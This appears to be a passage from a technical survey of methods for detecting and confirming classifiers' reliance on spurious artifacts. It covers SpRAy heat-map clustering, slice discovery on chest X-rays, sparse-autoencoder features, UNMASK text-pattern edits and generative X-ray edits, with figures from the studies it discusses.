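SpRAy then shrinks all the heat maps for a class to the same small size and measures how similar each pair is. A common choice is $s_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical heat maps and close to 0 for very different ones. These values form a matrix $S$. With $D$ as the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the method computes the eigenvalues of

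$$L = I - D^{-1}S.$$

The number of eigenvalues near zero indicates the number of well-separated groups. Suppose two of four heat maps highlight a corner and the other two highlight a horse, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs. Each row of $S$ adds up to 2.2, and the eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1 and 1. The jump after the second value suggests two groups. A person then looks at the images in each group and works out what they have in common.

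Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of everyday objects and animals. They examined a neural network and an older type of classifier, both with excellent test accuracy. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag in the lower left corner naming their source. For the older classifier, SpRAy sorted the horse photographs into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other signs of riding. In the other two, one of portrait-oriented photographs and one of landscape-oriented photographs, it relied on the tag.

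When the researchers cut off the tag, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The horses are the best-known example, but the researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heat maps. SpRAy revealed an artifact they had missed in the aeroplane photographs. The neural network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the borders. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers didn't notice this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes. They found it only after large gaps between the eigenvalues for aeroplanes suggested that the network was using several distinct strategies. Changing the padding strongly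 affected the network's output.

SpRAy can work even if the classifier labels every horse photograph correctly, because the heat maps for photographs with a tag may still differ from those without one. But if every horse photograph had the same tag in the same place, the heat maps might all look alike, and no group would stand out. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Ensuring medical AI safety*. They added timestamps to images of the digestive tract, and this dominant artifact did not clearly stand out as an outlier.

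The artifact's position also matters, because SpRAy compares heat maps location by location. Pahde and colleagues applied it to a network that detects melanoma, a type of skin cancer. They had added a black circle around the lesion in some images to imitate the view through a microscope, and the heat maps for those images formed a clear group. Images with rulers did not form a group until the researchers clustered relevance scores from inside the network, ignoring where in the image the scores came from.

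The researchers already knew that the collection contained rulers, which made that group easier to recognise. They also note that an unusual group may reflect a rare but medically valid sign. A person therefore has to identify what the images share and know enough medicine to judge whether it should affect the diagnosis.

### SpRAy on harder data

Delzer and Bender gave SpRAy a more demanding test in their 2026 reproducibility study. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images, and the rarest combinations of label and artifact had ten images each. They made two versions of all but one of the collections, with the artifact distributed differently in each version. Because they knew the artifact's value in every image, they could check how many images SpRAy put in the right group.

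| Task | Artifact | Share of each group's images that belonged there |
|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 82 to 100% |
| Smiling or not | How opaque a watermark is | 20 to 99% in one version, no usable groups in the other |
| Blond or not | Gender | No usable groups in either version |
| Cancer in tissue or not | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 65 to 100% in one version, usable groups for only one class in the other |
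| Early or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 63 to 97% |

The watermark result is surprising because the horse tag was a similar artifact, but every photograph of a face had a watermark, and only its opacity varied. SpRAy's worst group contained 30 photographs, only six of which belonged there.

Even these results took a lot of human help. Standard clustering programs almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional maps of the results. They also had to try many settings, of which the choice of network layer mattered most. A middle layer worked better than a late one for the squares but not for the more complex images. Heat maps that looked sensible to a person did not necessarily produce good groups. Delzer and Bender could recognise a good setting because they knew which artifact they were looking for, and they doubt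 that someone without this knowledge would get the same results.

Some groups formed around artifacts that the researchers had not planned. A few tissue images from one hospital, all with the same label, had a black bar across them that stood out more than the colour difference between hospitals. The blond and non-blond faces often formed groups by background colour instead of gender. The researchers counted these groups as failures because they needed groups based on hospital and gender. But the black bar would be a useful discovery for a developer looking for unknown artifacts. The study did not measure how much the classifiers relied on it.

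Developers often want such groups to correct a classifier and choose the version that works best across all of them, so mistakes in the groups affect that choice. For the smiling faces, one correction method retrained the classifier with a penalty for reacting to the watermark. The retrained classifier's average accuracy across the four combinations of label and watermark was 68.7 percent with the true groups and 57.0 percent with SpRAy's, compared with 51.3 percent for the uncorrected classifier.

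The correction itself may still have worked. Another version trained with SpRAy's faulty groups would have scored about as well as the best one trained with the true groups, but it did not stand out on the validation data. That data had only two examples of each rare combination, so a single wrong label could lead to choosing a worse version. For the follicles, Delzer and Bender found no meaningful relationship between this correction method's validation and test scores when it used SpRAy's groups. Scarce counterexamples therefore make it hard both to find the artifact and to tell whether a correction has worked.

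### Groups where the mistakes concentrate

Developers can also look for slices, or subgroups of examples that share a property, where a classifier makes unusually many mistakes. If the classifier relies on an artifact, its mistakes should concentrate among counterexamples and examples without the artifact.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) shows how much an average can conceal. Hidden stratification here means the presence of unrecognised subgroups within a class that can affect a classifier's performance. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on NIH chest X-rays and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. He then recorded which collapsed-lung cases in the test set had a drain.

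The network's AUC for a collapsed lung was 0.87 overall. It was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one.

The researchers also tested whether a program could have found the same subgroups. They grouped the images using the numbers that the network computes for each image just before its final answer. The grouping method was k-means, which puts each image in the cluster with the nearest average. Drains appeared in 17 percent of the images in a cluster with many mistakes and 84 percent of those in a cluster with few. A radiologist comparing the two clusters would probably have noticed the difference, but nobody tested this, since the researchers already knew about the drains.

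The same procedure did not work on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled as normal or abnormal. The network's AUC was 0.98 for abnormal images with metal hardware, such as screws, and 0.76 for those with worn joints. But hardware appeared in 29 percent of the high-error cluster and 26 percent of the low-error one, and worn joints in 12 percent and 8 percent, respectively. With differences this small, someone looking at the clusters would have had little chance of discovering the gap in AUC.

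Slices can also help explain a known difference in performance. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used them to study why networks detect collapsed lungs better in one sex than the other. The slices with poor results differed in how common chest drains were, and drains were not equally common in men and women. When the researchers balanced the test data so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Earlier work had already drawn attention to drains, so this is better evidence that slices can support an existing suspicion than that they can reveal an artifact nobody suspected.

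Other programs describe the slices in words. *Domino* (2022) uses a network that maps images and text into the same numerical space. It groups examples by their content and the classifier's mistakes, then searches for a phrase that fits each group. A person no longer has to work out what the images share, but the phrase can still be the wrong explanation.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) studied how people interpret slices and found that different people formed different hypotheses from the same slice. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a slice, the classifier did not necessarily do badly on all images of that kind. Suppose 16 of the 20 photographs in a slice show dogs indoors. One person may suspect the indoor setting, and another the dim light. If the collection has 400 other photographs of dogs indoors and the classifier does well on them, the setting is not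 the problem. Hypotheses like these can be tested by collecting new examples that fit the description and measuring the classifier's accuracy on them.

Such a check is also necessary because some groups will look bad by chance. Suppose a classifier gets 10 percent of examples wrong, with no pattern, and a program divides 1,000 examples into 20 groups of 50. There is about a 70 percent chance that at least one group will have nine or more mistakes, an error rate of at least 18 percent. Someone who studies that group long enough may well find something its members have in common.

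Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms in *ShortKit-ML*, which combines many methods for detecting shortcuts. These methods test attributes that somebody has named, such as age or sex, so they don't search for unknown artifacts. On artificial data without any shortcut, three of the 12 methods reported one every time. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms, but this rule would have missed the weakest real shortcut, which only five methods detected.

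Slice discovery fails completely when the data contain no counterexamples to the spurious correlation. If every wolf in the test set stands on snow and every husky on grass, a classifier that uses only snow makes no mistakes that could be grouped. Slice discovery did better with the chest drains because a fifth of the patients with a collapsed lung had no drain.

A few counterexamples may not be enough either. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered only clusters of more than 100 images. Suppose a cluster of about that size contains ten counterexamples, all misclassified, and the classifier gets 2 percent of the other images wrong. The cluster's error rate would be about 12 percent, which might attract attention, but nine out of ten of its images would be ordinary.

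*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises a different objection to clustering a network's internal numbers. Training encourages a network to ignore variation that doesn't help with the task, so the numbers may not reflect what the mistakes have in common. This seems a serious problem for something like image noise, which can cause mistakes without helping the network predict the label. It is less of a problem for shortcuts, because a network can't use an artifact without representing it somewhere.

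### Features inside the network

If a network has to represent an artifact to use it, developers can look for that representation directly. Individual units are often hard to interpret because one unit can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's internal activity from a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any one input. Because so few features are active at once, each often responds to one recognisable pattern.

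*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes how grouping examples exposed a flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One feature separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers therefore checked how the texts ended and found that ChatGPT's were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. This difference probably came from how the texts were cut or stored, not from who wrote them.

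A simple linear classifier would have led the researchers to the same flaw without the sparse autoencoder. They trained one on the same task and applied it to 2.8 million words and word fragments from a large text collection, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation. In both cases, the useful step was to gather the pieces of text that produced the strongest response and see what they had in common.

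The developer still has to decide whether such a pattern belongs to the task. People and ChatGPT may really use punctuation differently, and a detector of AI writing could reasonably use that difference. It would be much harder to justify using a stray space at the end of a file.

A developer can look first for units that behave unlike the others, rather than inspect every feature. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) do this in *DORA*, which compares units by the inputs that activate them most strongly. They can generate these inputs artificially, so the method also works without the original data. A unit that responds to watermarks should have little in common with units that respond to animals or objects. In the image classifiers they examined, the outliers often corresponded to spurious features.

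When Pahde and colleagues used *DORA* on their melanoma network, the outliers included units that responded to rulers and to white hair. A related method picked out units that responded to a bluish tint. On chest X-rays that the researchers had artificially brightened, the brightness was not clearly visible among the network's units, but clustering the images with SpRAy made it easy to detect. From a few example images, it is fairly easy to recognise a unit that responds to rulers but much harder to recognise one that responds to brightness.

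Artifacts can also affect models trained without labels. Developers often use such a model to turn images or texts into lists of numbers, then train many classifiers on those numbers. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) studies these models using explanations based on layer-wise relevance propagation, and reports that they widely rely on the wrong features. It traces the problem mainly to inductive biases, the preferences built into a learning method, rather than to the data alone.

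A developer who checks only their own labelled dataset can miss this problem. Even if the dataset is well balanced, the model that supplies the numbers may already emphasise an irrelevant feature and discard a useful one, so the developer would have to examine that model as well. Because that model has no labels of its own, somebody also has to decide which features should matter for each later use.

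### Describing explanations in words

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) combine explanations of a sound classifier's individual predictions with automatic descriptions. They first silence or add noise to tenth-of-a-second segments of a recording and measure how this changes the classifier's output. They keep the most important 10 percent of the recording and silence the rest. Six audio-language models, which can describe sounds in words, then each write a caption for what remains.

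For each audio-language model, a separate language model reads the captions for 30 recordings in a class and suggests five concepts that recur in that class but not in the others. The method keeps a concept only if it was suggested from the captions of at least three of the six audio-language models, which reduces the risk of reporting a sound that one model made up.

To test the method, the researchers chose recordings in which a target sound always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. They trained one network on these recordings and another on recordings without the second sound, and repeated this for five pairs of sounds. To see whether a network relied on the second sound, they compared its performance on test recordings with and without it. Each score in the table is the average of the network's accuracy on recordings that contain the target sound and its accuracy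 on recordings that don't.

| Target sound | Planted sound | Score with planted sound | Score without it | Related concept found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Car | Male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog | Clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

The networks learned four of the five planted correlations, and the method clearly named three of them. For the fourth, it returned only "Continuous Sound", so a person would have to listen to the recordings to recognise the wind. One of the audio-language models did name wind, but its answer was discarded because three models had to agree. The method did not falsely report the clock, which the network had not learned to use, or any of the planted sounds in networks trained without them.

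These results are encouraging, particularly because the training data contained no counterexamples. Every recording of applause contained laughter, and none of the recordings in the other classes did, so a search for slices with many mistakes would have had few mistakes to find. But a planted sound that is in every recording of a class is also easy to find among 30 recordings. The study did not test an artifact that occurs in only a few percent of a class's recordings.

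The absence of false alarms also depends on what the researchers counted as a success. For the applause network trained without laughter, the method returned "Beep", "Applause", "Crowd Noise" and "Explosion", and they counted this as a success because the list included "Applause". They explain "Explosion" as a misidentified burst of clapping and suggest that "Beep" came from music that the method had cut into short pieces. Of the 30 recordings, 15 had labels related to music and 21 had labels related to crowds.

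Bolaños and colleagues see the crowd noise as a sign that their method can discover shortcuts nobody planted. They may be right, but they did not test whether removing the crowd noise changed the network's answers. A developer with this list would have to listen to the recordings to rule out explosions, then run a separate test to find out whether the network relied on the crowd noise.

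## How can one confirm that a classifier relies on a suspected artifact?

A developer who suspects that a network uses crowd noise to recognise applause can remove the crowd noise from some recordings and measure how the output changes. Researchers call this a counterfactual edit if the correct label stays the same. Over $n$ inputs, a simple measure of reliance is the average change in the output:

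$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_i \text{ with the artifact}) - f(x_i \text{ without it})\big].$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the label associated with the artifact. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score is similar, but counts how often the predicted label changes.

Pasting a metal tag onto an X-ray is a more informative test than comparing X-rays that happen to have a tag with X-rays that don't, because pasting leaves the lungs unchanged. In the imaginary hospital, the tagged patients are the most seriously ill, so a classifier that ignored the tag would probably still give their X-rays higher scores.

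A developer can also use an external test set, such as data from another hospital, in which the artifact may no longer predict the label. This doesn't require editing the inputs or suspecting a particular artifact. But two hospitals differ in many ways, so a drop in performance has several possible explanations.

### COVID-19 classifiers at other hospitals

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used both tests in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 classifiers, with 408 X-rays from Cohen's collection as the positive source and 112,120 from NIH as the negative source. They trained other networks on the two Valencian collections, with 1,596 images in the positive source and 96,270 in the negative one. They then tested each network on held-out images from its own pair of collections and on images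 from the other pair.

The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for the networks trained on one dataset and from 0.995 to 0.70 for those trained on the other. Measured from 0.5, the AUC of guessing, these are falls of 47 and 60 percent, which is roughly consistent with DeGrave and colleagues' statement that the networks trained on Cohen's and NIH's images lost half of their performance. The result for the Valencian images surprised the researchers, who had expected fewer spurious correlations in data from a single region.

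They then tested other possible reasons for the drop. Complex networks may be especially prone to shortcuts, so they tried a smaller network and a simple linear classifier, but the gap did not shrink. Training the network to predict one label per image, instead of several conditions at once, did not shrink it either.

A positive label might also have meant different things in the two datasets. Most of Cohen's images came from scientific publications, which tend to show clear signs of disease. The Valencian labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Valencian images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

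They conclude that spurious correlations are the best explanation. But a network that had learned real signs of disease might also fail to recognise them in images with different contrast or sharpness. Ruling this out requires more direct evidence of what the networks relied on.

### Swapping the side markers

DeGrave and colleagues first used heat maps to look for candidate cues. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted arrows, image edges, the outline of the heart, and the markers that show the patient's left or right side.

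They also trained a pair of image-generating networks. One of them, $G$, turned COVID-19-negative X-rays into images resembling the positive ones, and the other, $F$, did the reverse. Two further networks learned to tell generated images from real ones, which pushed the generators to reproduce any systematic difference between the sources. To stop the generators from simply inventing a new patient, the training procedure penalised differences between an original image and the result of converting it and then converting it back:

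$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert F(G(x)) - x\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\,\lVert G(F(y)) - y\rVert_1.$$

The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. They also frequently added or removed side markers and changed the brightness at the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the converted images to the opposite class, so most of what they relied on was among these changes. But the generators changed the lungs and the markers together, so this result doesn't show how much each affected the classification.

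To test the markers alone, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray, so each image still had a marker, but in the style of the other source. The table gives the classifier's output as log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) and the corresponding probability of COVID-19.

| X-ray | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, given the positive image's marker | −13.86 (about one in a million) | −0.01 (50%) |
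| Positive, given the negative image's marker | 10.00 (99.995%) | 4.37 (98.8%) |

Pasting any patch into an image might change a network's output, whatever the patch shows. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and counted how many changed the output more than the marker did. If $r$ of $n$ patches did so, the p-value is $(r+1)/(n+1)$. It was 0.001 for the positive image, so none of the random patches had a larger effect than the marker. It was 0.005 for the negative image, so four of them did.

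In a similar test, they moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where shoulders tend to be in the positive images. This raised the log odds of COVID-19 by about 6.5, again more than all but four of 1,000 random patches did, but the predicted probability stayed below 1 percent.

These figures come from individual example images, so they don't measure a marker's average effect. But they show that changing a medically meaningless detail can move a prediction from near certainty to roughly even odds. The network still gave the positive image a 98.8 percent probability of COVID-19 with the "wrong" marker, so it must have relied on other features as well. The swap can't show whether those features were in the lungs.

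### Shortcuts that also work at the external site

A shortcut is one plausible cause of a drop in external performance. However, good external performance does not rule out a shortcut, because a classifier that uses only the metal tag would do just as well at a second hospital with the same tagging habits.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that their own external tests may have missed artifacts that were present in both datasets. Shoulder height differed similarly between positive and negative images in both, so a network could have used it in either. They also trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these had an AUC of at least 0.949 even on the other dataset. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both datasets, a classifier could improve its predictions by recognising sex without detecting any disease.

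They conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because about half of it disappeared on data from elsewhere and some of the rest probably came from shortcuts that also worked there. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much those shortcuts contributed or test whether the COVID-19 classifiers used a patient's sex.

An external test is more informative when the suspected artifact is known to have a different relationship with the label in the external data. For example, a hospital that tags every patient would be a good place to test for reliance on tags. But choosing such a hospital requires already suspecting the tags, and one of the main advantages of an external test over editing is that it doesn't otherwise require a specific suspicion.

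### Photographs with and without a cue

When images are hard to edit, researchers sometimes compare natural images that do and don't contain a suspected cue. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) did this in *SpurLens* with multimodal models that answer questions about images. For each object, such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 listed 32 things that often appear near it, and the researchers removed unsuitable suggestions. An object detector then scored every photograph for each remaining cue. The researchers took the photographs with the highest and lowest scores, usually 50 or 100 of each, and asked the model being tested whether the object was in each one.

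They repeated the test on photographs without the object to measure how often a model still reported it. The table shows averages for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, using the cue with the largest effect for each object.

| Model | Object present: model reports it, with cue | Object present: without cue | Object absent: model reports it, with cue | Object absent: without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
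| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Picking the largest of many gaps exaggerates the effect. Suppose a model recognises an object in 90 percent of photographs regardless of any cue, and we compare two random groups of 100 photographs for each of 20 cues. The largest gap will typically be about 8 percentage points. Hosseini and colleagues checked their gaps against a random baseline and found evidence that they were not due to chance alone, but the true effects are probably smaller than those in the table.

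Ravuru and Srivastava object that such comparisons measure correlation rather than the cue's effect. A fire hydrant in a warehouse may be harder to recognise because it is smaller, partly hidden or an unusual model, rather than because there is no street around it. The results for absent objects avoid this problem, since there is no hydrant whose appearance could differ. But they depend on accurate labels, and a street scene is more likely than a kitchen to contain a distant hydrant that nobody recorded. Hosseini and colleagues excluded three kinds of object from this test because they were so often unlabelled in the collection.

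### Proposing, counting and editing text patterns

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK searches for unknown patterns and runs an edit test on each one. For MNLI, GPT-4o receives 5,000 sentence pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns "true" or "false" for any pair. One rule, for example, checks whether the second sentence contains "never" or any of 20 other negation words.

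Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty rules. In the MNLI run, 172 of 625 proposals remained after the program removed duplicates and rules that still didn't work.

The program then splits the examples into two parts. On the larger part, it calculates how strongly each pattern is associated with each label and corrects for the number of tests. It discards patterns that have an odds ratio below 1.5 or fail the same checks on the smaller part. It ranks the remaining patterns by odds ratio, how often they occur with the label, and how accurately they predict it, and keeps the top ten.

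About 32 percent of contradictions satisfied the negation rule, compared with about 14 percent of other pairs, which gives an odds ratio of 2.86. In the paper's introduction, this odds ratio is given for "never" alone.

Such figures alone don't show reliance, so UNMASK next tests the classifier on counterexamples to each pattern. If the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often for these counterexamples, UNMASK goes on to the edits. All ten patterns passed this step for both BERT and RoBERTa.

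GPT-4o next rewrites pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. The code that detects the pattern checks that it is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer. If an edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. UNMASK counts a pattern as confirmed if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. One full run of discovery and editing cost about $10 in model fees.

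The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table gives details for five of the ten.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average change in the label's probability | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 points | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 points | Both |
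| The second sentence contains a negation word | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 points | Neither |

The last row is weaker evidence against reliance than it seems. The average fall was nearly as large as for the negation rule, but UNMASK tested only 27 edited pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had a power of 0.34, or about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. They still think the models probably do not use this pattern, but the result is better described as inconclusive.

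### Edits that change more than the pattern

A person checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and judged that five had not fully preserved the label. In these borderline cases, the edit had, for instance, softened "never" to "rarely" and moved a contradiction or an entailment towards neutral. A good classifier should lower its probability for the old label after such an edit. A 50-point drop in a tenth of the pairs would lower the average by 5 points, even if the classifier used no shortcut. That would account for much of the 7.9-point fall for negation, but only a third of the 15-point fall for shared words.

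One edit can also remove several patterns. In an example about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o deleted "all" from the first sentence and replaced "neither" and "no one" in the second, which removed four of the ten patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured change is therefore an upper bound on what each pattern contributes.

The sentiment experiment was partly a check for false alarms. The edits confirmed none of the five word patterns that UNMASK could test on one collection of reviews and none of the eight on another, with average changes of only 0.26 and 0.67 points. BERT may still use words like "terrible", because an edit that keeps the review negative has to leave other evidence of the opinion.

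UNMASK also confirmed all ten patterns it found in a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Removing religious words such as "Muslim", which are not reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic, lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 43 points on average. Removing insults such as "idiot", which are reasonable evidence, lowered it by 67.

### Patterns in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the search, without the edits, to RewardBench2, a collection of examples for testing reward models, which help train a chatbot by scoring its answers. Each example contains a prompt, an answer that counts as better and one that counts as worse. UNMASK searched each of RewardBench2's six parts separately.

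| Part | Pattern in the answer | More common among | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Worse answers | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Worse answers | 6.11 |
| Safety | An apology | Better answers | 25.5 |
| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Better answers | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Better answers | 2.83 |
| Ties | Names of the Harry Potter houses | Better answers | 3.60 |

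In the remaining part, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant.

Some of these patterns may be relevant to the task. A chatbot asked for someone's private details should often refuse, and refusals tend to include an apology. The names of the Harry Potter houses may be correct answers to a question about them, although Ravuru and Srivastava attribute that pattern to noise in the labelling. There is less reason to think that offering to solve a problem "step by step" makes the solution better.

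The researchers did not test any reward model on these patterns, so the odds ratios are not evidence that one relies on them. The correlations can still distort a test. If two reward models were equally good at recognising answers that stay on topic, one biased towards short answers would gain points on the "Focus" part, and one biased towards long answers would lose them.

### Adding a disease to an X-ray

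Researchers can now use image generators to edit features that cannot be cut out and pasted. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) combines a chest X-ray generator with a program for modifying images. A user supplies an X-ray and a phrase such as "right upper lobe mass", and the system adds the finding and is designed to leave the rest of the patient's anatomy unchanged.

Two radiologists examined 800 edited X-rays, made from 100 real ones without any recorded disease. They judged about 93 percent realistic. For six of the eight conditions, they found the disease the edit was meant to add in 89 to 99 percent of the images. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, because the edits were less reliable.

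Cooke and colleagues then gave original and edited images to four existing classifiers that each predict several conditions. Adding one disease to an image changed the predictions for all the others. For example, adding a lung mass raised one classifier's predictions for the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points in its ranking of X-rays. They conclude that the classifiers use one disease as a shortcut for another.

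The edits themselves could explain some of this. An enlarged heart appeared in 92 percent of the images to which the researchers had tried to add oedema (fluid in the lungs), and in 35 to 50 percent of those edited to add the other conditions. A classifier that predicted an enlarged heart in these images would often have been right. The two conditions occur together in real patients, but the test needs edits that change only one of them. The change in predictions for hernia after adding oedema is better evidence of a shortcut, because the radiologists rarely found unrequested conditions that were medically unrelated to the requested one.

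All of this concerns diseases that occur together, not artifacts such as side markers or scanner types. The same approach might work for artifacts, but only if the generator can change them without changing the anatomy. A generator trained on hospital data may have learned the same spurious correlations as the classifier, and could add a chest drain whenever someone asks it to add a collapsed lung.

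Cooke and colleagues also trained a classifier on a mixture of real and edited images. It relied less on unrelated diseases and had a higher AUC than a comparable classifier trained only on real images, for all six conditions in internal tests and for five in external tests. But the editing procedure introduced a new artifact, because every edited image had exactly one added disease, and the new classifier tended to underestimate a condition when another was present.

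### Inputs unlike real data

An edited input can also affect a classifier simply because it looks unusual. Cooke and colleagues note that their edited X-rays may contain subtle changes that radiologists can't see. One check is to run an X-ray through the generator without requesting any disease. If the predictions still change, the generator's own traces are partly responsible. DeGrave and colleagues used random patches as a similar check for pasted markers.

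Hosseini and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to delete objects from photographs. They removed the pieces of each image that contained the object before the model processed them, then asked the model whether the object was there. On COCO, Qwen2-VL answered yes for 15.1 percent of the edited photographs without the cue, compared with 1.8 percent of natural photographs that had neither the object nor the cue. It also answered yes for 5.5 percent of black images. The researchers suggest that the models did badly because the edited images were unlike ordinary ones. The outline of the missing area may also have indicated what had been there.

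Comparing edited photographs with and without the cue is more useful, because both groups had pieces missing. Qwen2-VL reported the deleted object in 35.3 percent of the edited photographs with the cue, more than twice as often as in those without it. The strangeness of the edits alone does not easily explain this difference.
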